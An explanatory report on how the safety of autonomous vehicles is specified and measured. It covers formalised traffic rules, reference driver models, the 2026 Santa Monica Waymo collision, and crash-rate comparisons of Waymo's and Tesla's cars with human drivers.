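Most of what a driver must do comes from traffic law. Researchers have translated parts of it into temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists such translations of German rules for motorways, dual carriageways and intersections, and notes that they mostly use the operator "always", written □.

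For example, German law generally requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a method for checking driving decisions made by a language model, defines two conditions from which one can write the rule as

$$\square\,\big(\text{precedes}(o, e) \rightarrow \text{keeps-safe-distance}(e, o)\big)$$

In words, whenever vehicle *o* is ahead of the car *e*, *e* is keeping a safe distance from *o*. A program can check this at each time step in a log and list the moments when it is false.

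The logic still needs a number for "safe distance". *SanDRA* gives

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v t_d + \frac{v^2}{2|a|} - \frac{v_o^2}{2|a_o|}$$

where *v* and *v<sub>o</sub>* are the two speeds, *t<sub>d</sub>* is the reaction time, and *a* and *a<sub>o</sub>* are the braking limits. This is the RSS formula without the acceleration during the response. With the same values as before it gives 21.6 metres, so a car following at 25 metres would satisfy this version of the law and violate RSS. Both seem to be reasonable interpretations of "far enough".

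"Always" can also be too strict. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the formula becomes false immediately, although the self-driving car has done nothing wrong. A better version would allow the car a few seconds to restore the gap. RSS avoids this problem because it is based on how the car responds once the gap is too small. The result is also only true or false, so the logic doesn't distinguish a gap that was 10 centimetres short from one that was 10 metres short, and it doesn't specify what the car should do when it can't obey every rule at once.

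### Rulebooks for conflicting rules

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. A car that never crosses solid lines will wait behind the van indefinitely. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy to handle such conflicts.

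In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible path a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

One of their examples has an obstacle in the lane and four possible paths, which they score as follows:

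| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: cross the boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: cross it and take a longer way round | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest here and path length lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If keeping clear ranks above staying in the lane, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. If the rulebook leaves those two rules unranked, it rules out *a* and ranks *c* above *d*, but it doesn't rank *b* against *c*, so the developer may pick either. An investigator can then tell whether a car broke the rulebook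 or did something the rulebook allowed.

The toy planner from the beginning added its penalties together, so enough saved time could outweigh a broken road rule. A strict ranking prevents this, but it can produce absurd results. If the highest rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, a path with a probability of 0.0010% beats one with 0.0011%, even if the safer path takes an hour longer, so developers would need a threshold below which the difference doesn't count.

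The ranking can also involve a moral choice. In another example, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the object. Applied strictly, this ranking could make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a minor one that would be its own fault. The researchers would prefer national regulations, based on public debate, to set such priorities.

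### Reference driver models

People often want to know whether a good driver would have avoided a crash. Distance formulas and rulebooks don't answer this directly. A reference driver model calculates how a specified human driver would have responded in the same situation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, says the specified driver should be careful and competent, because a car could drive as well as a poor driver and still be unsafe.

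UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains a model driver with fixed timings. If another car cuts in, timing starts when that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

Suppose the car that cuts in is 10 metres per second slower and keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres more before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids the collision if the gap is at least 21 metres when timing starts, and an ADS must avoid it too. At 15 metres the model driver would crash, so the regulation does not treat the collision as preventable.

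The regulation includes a second calculation, the fuzzy safety model, in which the car brakes gently as a situation becomes risky and harder when it becomes dangerous. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model's reaction time is also 0.75 seconds, and its braking ranges from a comfortable 4 m/s² to a maximum of 6 m/s². In a cut-in, the car brakes only if the other vehicle is ahead, slower and already moving sideways towards it, so it would not slow down for a vehicle that merely might pull out.

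Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. The driver is sober, never looks at a phone and happens to be watching the right place. Unlike the driver in Regulation 157, this one has no fixed reaction time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo fitted a straight line to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

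$$T_{\text{response}} = \alpha + \beta\, T_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here *T*<sub>ramp</sub> is the time over which the evidence of danger builds up, and *α* and *β* come from the data. The model driver responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves across, which has a short ramp, than to one that drifts slowly out of its lane. Lowering *α* makes the model driver respond faster in every situation, much like choosing a higher percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses NIEON as the benchmark its own cars must meet in simulated collision-avoidance tests.

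In September 2022, Waymo (2022) released two papers on response timing and on comparing its cars with human drivers. One study simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, putting NIEON, a model of a sober and attentive human driver, and Waymo's software in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's error. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's software. Most of the improvement over the real outcomes therefore came from paying attention, which any sober driver could do, and a smaller part came from the software's advantage over an attentive human.

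The number of crashes was small, Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the software is now over four years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Each test also began with a conflict that someone else had started. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that virtual testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and has no comprehensive way to assess good driving. A driver who approaches every school at 25 mph but brakes very well could do well in such tests.

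### The "competent and careful" standard

The UN framework of June 2026 extends the idea of a good human driver from motorway lane keeping to automated driving in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft required an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

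According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the wording for the accompanying guidance, the phrase describes a general concept rather than a single model with fixed timings. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination of approaches, and no approach is presumed to be better than the others. They may also compare the car with data on a population of drivers, provided that they select and interpret the data appropriately.

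This flexibility is sensible, because a model of emergency braking doesn't help much in judging how a car behaves at a school crossing. But it allows two manufacturers to meet the same requirement with different imaginary drivers. If one manufacturer's driver takes 1.2 seconds to respond and the other's takes 0.8, the first manufacturer can defend collisions that the second can't. An authority that wants to reject a car may then have to dispute the manufacturer's definition of a careful driver before it can discuss how the car drives.

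### Santa Monica, 2026: the speed before the child appeared

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead.

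The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and struck her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if both figures are right, the car's quick response probably spared her a much worse injury. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reported that Waymo's Mauricio Peña used the same comparison at a Senate hearing to argue that the car had "mitigated harm".

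Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, rejects the comparison. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, assumes that Waymo's model is NIEON or something similar, and that it starts from the moment the girl became visible. He argues that a careful driver would have acted earlier, because children often run out between vehicles at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he said that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

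Some rough arithmetic shows how much the earlier speed matters. Assume that both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s² and that the attentive human takes 0.8 seconds to begin. Waymo's two impact speeds then imply that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. Keep those timings and let the girl appear at the same distance, but change the speed at which the car approaches:

| Speed when she appears | Impact speed with Waymo's timing | Impact speed with the attentive human's timing |
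|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The first row reproduces Waymo's claim. But a human approaching at 13 mph would have avoided the girl altogether, despite reacting more slowly than the car that hit her. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the Waymo itself would have stopped. (Real brakes take time to reach full force, and a slower car would have met her at a different moment, so these are not estimates of what would have happened that morning.)

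The disagreement is therefore about what speed a careful driver would have chosen. Koopman's case is stronger than it first appeared, because the Waymo had just dropped somebody off at the school and had every opportunity to register the time and place. But he wrote before the NTSB published its facts, and he assumed that the car had not adapted to the situation, when it was travelling 8 mph below the limit. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, noted that Waymos obey speed limits, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Measuring how fast drivers pass that queue at half past eight would help to show what speed is typical there, but somebody would still have to decide which of those drivers counted as careful.

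Waymo's figures also need an independent check. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video. The video would show what the girl was doing before she emerged, and perhaps whether any part of her was visible earlier.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model that could, in principle, address Koopman's objection. It developed the model, called ReD (Reference Driver), with Delft University of Technology and presented it in June 2026. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the driver updates her beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. To apply ReD to the Santa Monica case, Waymo would have to start the simulation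 before the girl appeared and use it to set the simulated driver's speed along the queue.

Waymo is releasing the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test ReD. They have good reason to, because *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which seems to be an earlier version of the same research, discloses that four of its contributors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the work in Delft.

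NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, a question that Waymo's comparison left out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, also covers how the system is meant to behave around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and still lists the case as ongoing in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without reporting an outcome.

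## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The Santa Monica dispute concerns one collision. To find out whether robotaxis hurt people more or less often than human drivers, researchers count crashes over many millions of miles and compare the rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on matching roads in matching vehicles. It is hard to count the same kinds of crash on both sides, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police.

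### What companies must report

American crash counts come from the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS) or driver assistance. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a crash counts if the system was on during it or at any time in the 30 seconds before. The company has five days to report an ADS crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

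Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report. Since the amendment, they must be reported only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car was the only vehicle or struck something. Previously, even scraping the car's underside while turning into a parking lot was a reportable crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore result from the new threshold alone.

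The SGO doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to add that requirement. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, which NHTSA did not design for comparing technologies. NHTSA left the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a regulation. Waymo voluntarily publishes its rider-only miles (those driven with no human driver in the car). IIHS found that no other company did, which is why nearly all the evidence on robotaxi crash rates concerns Waymo.

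### Why the raw counts mislead

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in the SGO data for four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million. From these figures, Waymo would seem to crash three times as often as people do.

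The national crash rate for human drivers counts each crash once, even when it involves several vehicles, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's rate. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles between them, although each driver has had one in 100. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits a car outside its fleet has also had one crash in 100 miles. The fair comparison is therefore with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, which raises the national human figure from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

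Comparing 3.3 with 5.6 is still unfair, because police never hear about many small collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Researchers therefore focus on crashes that both sources record fairly well, such as those that injure someone or deploy an airbag.

### Building the human benchmark

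In Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Waymo's researchers set out how to build benchmarks from police-reported crashes. They take state crash records and mileage for the places where Waymo operates, keep only passenger vehicles, and remove freeways. Waymo then adjusts the result for location and, in the case of injury crashes, for those that nobody reported:

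$$B = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_k w_k\,\frac{C_k}{M_k}$$

Here *C<sub>k</sub>* is the number of crashed human-driven vehicles in area *k*, *M<sub>k</sub>* is the number of miles people drove there, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, and *u* is the share of crashes missing from police records.

Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark for the same mix of driving is 4.8, so Waymo's record looks much better after the adjustment. That seems fair, since a human driving the same streets would face the same traffic, but an error in the estimates of where people drive would change the result.

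For injury crashes, Waymo sets *u* at 32%, an NHTSA estimate drawn from police and insurance data and a national phone survey. Dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. To June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the corrected benchmark was 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the benchmark is about 2.56 and the reduction is about 74%. (Waymo doesn't publish that second figure; it is a recalculation from the rounded rates.)

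The true share of unreported crashes in these cities may be higher or lower than 32%. But even if human drivers reported every injury crash, Waymo would still have about a quarter as many. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected for unreported crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage slightly.

### The hour of the day

Robotaxis differ from other vehicles in when they drive as well as where. They are busy when the bars close, but official mileage is an annual average that doesn't show who was driving at that hour.

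*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used traffic data from the company Inrix to estimate how human crash rates vary by hour and day. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's fleet would have a crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times that of human drivers in general. In 127 million miles driven through September 2025, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark, 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

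These reductions are close to those on Waymo's public page, which adjusts for location but not for the hour, so leaving out the hour doesn't seem to exaggerate Waymo's advantage. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*, estimates 359 avoided injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Impaired driving is most common late at night, so part of Waymo's advantage comes from eliminating drunk and tired driving. A passenger who chooses a Waymo over a sober taxi driver at midnight therefore gains less than these figures suggest.

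### Waymo's results to June 2026

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, examined 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes of this type in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types studied, though the rare types may have had too few crashes to show a difference.

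The fleet has since driven almost five times as far. Waymo now publishes results for 271.3 million rider-only miles, and multiplying its rates by the miles in each city gives the expected and observed numbers of injury crashes:

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Observed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
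| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the benchmark is over three times as high as in Phoenix. The overall 82% reduction therefore depends heavily on San Francisco's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction is still 73%.

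For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for the benchmark. The unrounded reduction corresponds to three crashes for Waymo where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance matters with so few crashes, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and lists it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even if ten of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, which is deliberately pessimistic, the reduction would be 78%.

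The improvement varies a good deal between types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Observed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
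| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

(The listed types add up to slightly less than the totals.) Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. An ADS can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has much less control over whether the car behind hits it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines which vehicle struck the other, using SGO reports from all operators between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the self-driving vehicle hit the one in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one vehicle in each position.

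Self-driving cars may still have contributed to some of these rear-end crashes by braking when the driver behind did not expect it. Jang argues that there is no sign of this in the data, because self-driving cars were not stationary unusually often when hit from behind. But they were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so they were more often moving. A car that had just braked sharply for a shadow might well still be moving when the driver behind hit it. Settling the question would require the cars' logs, or at least a record of their braking in the seconds before each impact.

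### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a fleet of thousands of cars needs years to produce a useful comparison. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were safer than the American average, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate *λ* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is

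$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.09, a researcher needs a distance over which a fleet at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of no deaths:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/10^8} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the average would have only a 55% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Passing would show only that the fleet's rate was below average, perhaps by very little. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes billions of miles, because the researcher has to distinguish two similar rates.

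Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance the formula requires if there are no deaths. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The comparison counts this crash even though the Waymo was not at fault, because the human figures also include crashes in which the driver was blameless. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

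The national average isn't the right benchmark for Waymo, since it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Where the human rate is higher, it takes fewer miles to show that self-driving cars have a lower rate. If human drivers had 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 150 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

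Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Only three of its crashes involved serious or fatal injuries, so at most three were fatal, apart from any cases still waiting for a police report. But the national rate would produce about three deaths over this distance, so Waymo's record could still be average. It would be surprising if a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes had as many deaths as human drivers. So far, though, a lower death rate is an inference from less severe crashes, which are easier to measure because there are more of them, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains.

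### Checks by IIHS and insurers

Most of these results come from Waymo employees, who also built the benchmarks. Outsiders can repeat the calculations because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage, its classification of each crash and the data for the location adjustment. However, they have to trust the company's mileage figures.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, carried out a separate analysis for IIHS. They reduced the robotaxi count instead of raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes. They went through reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver.

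Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Their crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

The comparison is weakest in its judgement about which crashes people would report. Jang had a language model apply a written rule to similar reports, and 26.8% of the crashes qualified or might have. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be 61%. If Waymo's count doubled, the reduction would still be 37%, so the finding that there is a reduction seems to hold.

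The results by city are less reassuring. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest among the five cities. Both results could be right, since the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries and covers older software. But Waymo's location adjustment may also make the San Francisco benchmark too high, and somebody outside the company should check that first.

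The IIHS researchers Teoh and Kidd worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, in *RAVE checklist*). Agreeing on rules in advance is sensible, but it means both groups could share a blind spot.

Insurance claims are a different kind of check because they don't depend on police records. Waymo summarises two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In the first, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, covering 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. These are liability claims, which people make when they think the other side should pay, so the data will usually leave out crashes in which someone hits a Waymo from behind. The studies are therefore a better guide to the harm Waymo's cars are responsible for than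 to how often they crash. They are not fully independent, since Waymo collaborated on them.

### Which human drivers?

The police-report benchmarks include people who are drunk, texting or driving a 20-year-old car. Waymo defends this choice by saying that it wants to measure how its service affects current road safety, for which the average driver is the right comparison. This comparison is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't establish that the ADS drives as well as the "competent and careful" human in the UN framework. Crash rates probably can't establish that, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive.

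The larger Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. The reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so those features explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles at the time. Waymo says that no public data now exist for comparing such drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. Uber and Lyft could presumably supply them.

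Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle without passengers. In his comparison, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity.

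Empty cars probably make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but they can't explain the whole difference. The best evidence for this is Waymo's airbag data, since airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent than the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries.

### What the comparison leaves out

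If a Waymo stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the Waymo may have contributed without touching anything. The SGO covers such cases, but Waymo excludes them from its crash rates because police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact. The rule is even-handed, though it would hide a problem if robotaxis provoked more of these crashes than people do. A researcher could count them separately in the SGO reports, but would have no human figure to compare them with. (Violations and stoppages that cause no crash are missing too.)

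The tables above also exclude freeways, so they don't support any claim about freeway safety. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and its freeway rides are now paused. A comparison would need a separate benchmark and many freeway miles, because people have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets.

The published total also combines all software versions since the service began, and a cumulative average is slow to reveal a deterioration. Waymo's total was 220.6 million miles in March 2026, and the following quarter added 50.7 million. If the injury crash rate had doubled in that quarter, the overall reduction would have been about 79% instead of 82%, a difference that is easy to miss. Waymo argues correctly that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, but quarterly results would be a better warning,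 even with wide error bars.

New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo operates in 13 areas, but the tables cover only five, none of which gets much snow. Good results in Phoenix and Los Angeles are some evidence of how the cars will perform in the next warm city with wide roads, but much weaker evidence of how they will perform in winter.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes the average number of miles between collisions for customers' cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and compares it with human driving. CleanTechnica calls the company's safety statistics "by and large useless" because they are too broad. The main problem is that a human supervises these cars. If the software makes a mistake and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to count. The figure therefore measures a person and a driver-assistance system together, and can't be compared with Waymo's rider-only rate.

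The mix of roads can distort the comparison further. Suppose a driver has one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets. If 80% of her miles are on freeways, she averages 625,000 miles between crashes. If only 20% are, she averages 294,000, although she drives equally well in both cases. A fair comparison would need Tesla's mileage by road type and place, a benchmark of similarly new cars, and the same definition of a collision for both.

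Tesla's robotaxis are a better comparison because some of them drive without supervision. Tesla must report their crashes under the SGO, so outsiders can count the crashes and see recorded injuries and airbag deployments. Outsiders may not always learn what happened, because the order lets a company ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its ODD.

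Calculating a rate also requires crashes and miles from the same kind of ride, and some of the rides weren't fully driverless. The form asks what kind of operator the vehicle had, but companies answer differently. Jang found that Waymo entered "None" for driverless trips, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Anyone counting Tesla's driverless crashes would first have to find out how Tesla uses that field.

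Tesla's robotaxis have driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 6.5 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, so two or fewer would be decent evidence that the robotaxis did better. But the right benchmark is probably lower, because Tesla's routes are low-speed. Average drivers would have only about 0.3 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance, so the robotaxis could have none and still drive much worse than average.

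## Measuring bad driving that causes no crash

On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder, and other vehicles drove around it for two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the case in a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The review found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

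If the SUV had got past safely, no crash count would have included the stop. The company's published crash rates leave out even the collision that did happen, because the Waymo touched nothing. A robotaxi can also run a red light on an empty road or hold up an ambulance without affecting its crash rate.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public measure of bad driving that causes no crash was California's disengagement report. Each year, companies testing self-driving cars there told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how far their test cars had driven autonomously, and when and why they had left that mode. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that someone had to switch it off for safety, usually a test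 driver who took immediate control.

Companies had to judge for themselves when safety required a takeover. Suppose a test driver gets worried and takes over 100 times in 10,000 miles, and five of those takeovers prevent a crash. If the company reports every takeover, it has one disengagement per 100 miles. If it replays the takeovers in simulation and reports only those five, it has one per 2,000 miles with the same car. It could also improve its figure by testing on quieter streets or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, though waiting longer would make the testing more dangerous.

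Even state bodies described the rule differently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the Assembly's definition. The reports also covered only cars on testing permits, which drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo's commercial rides, which carried most of the passengers, were exempt.

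The DMV dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, on the grounds that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. It says stakeholders had asked for a replacement that didn't require them to report routine takeovers. Companies benefit from reporting less, but the old figures were so hard to compare that the public probably hasn't lost much.

### What California counts now

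The new measures come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and the Assembly's overview:

| Measure | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, because a malfunction prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving | Cars with a test driver |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless test cars and robotaxis in service |
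| Hard braking | The ADS slows the car by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars |
| Miles travelled | Miles driven autonomously on public roads | Test cars and robotaxis in service |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer reports an alleged traffic violation by a car that was driving itself | All |

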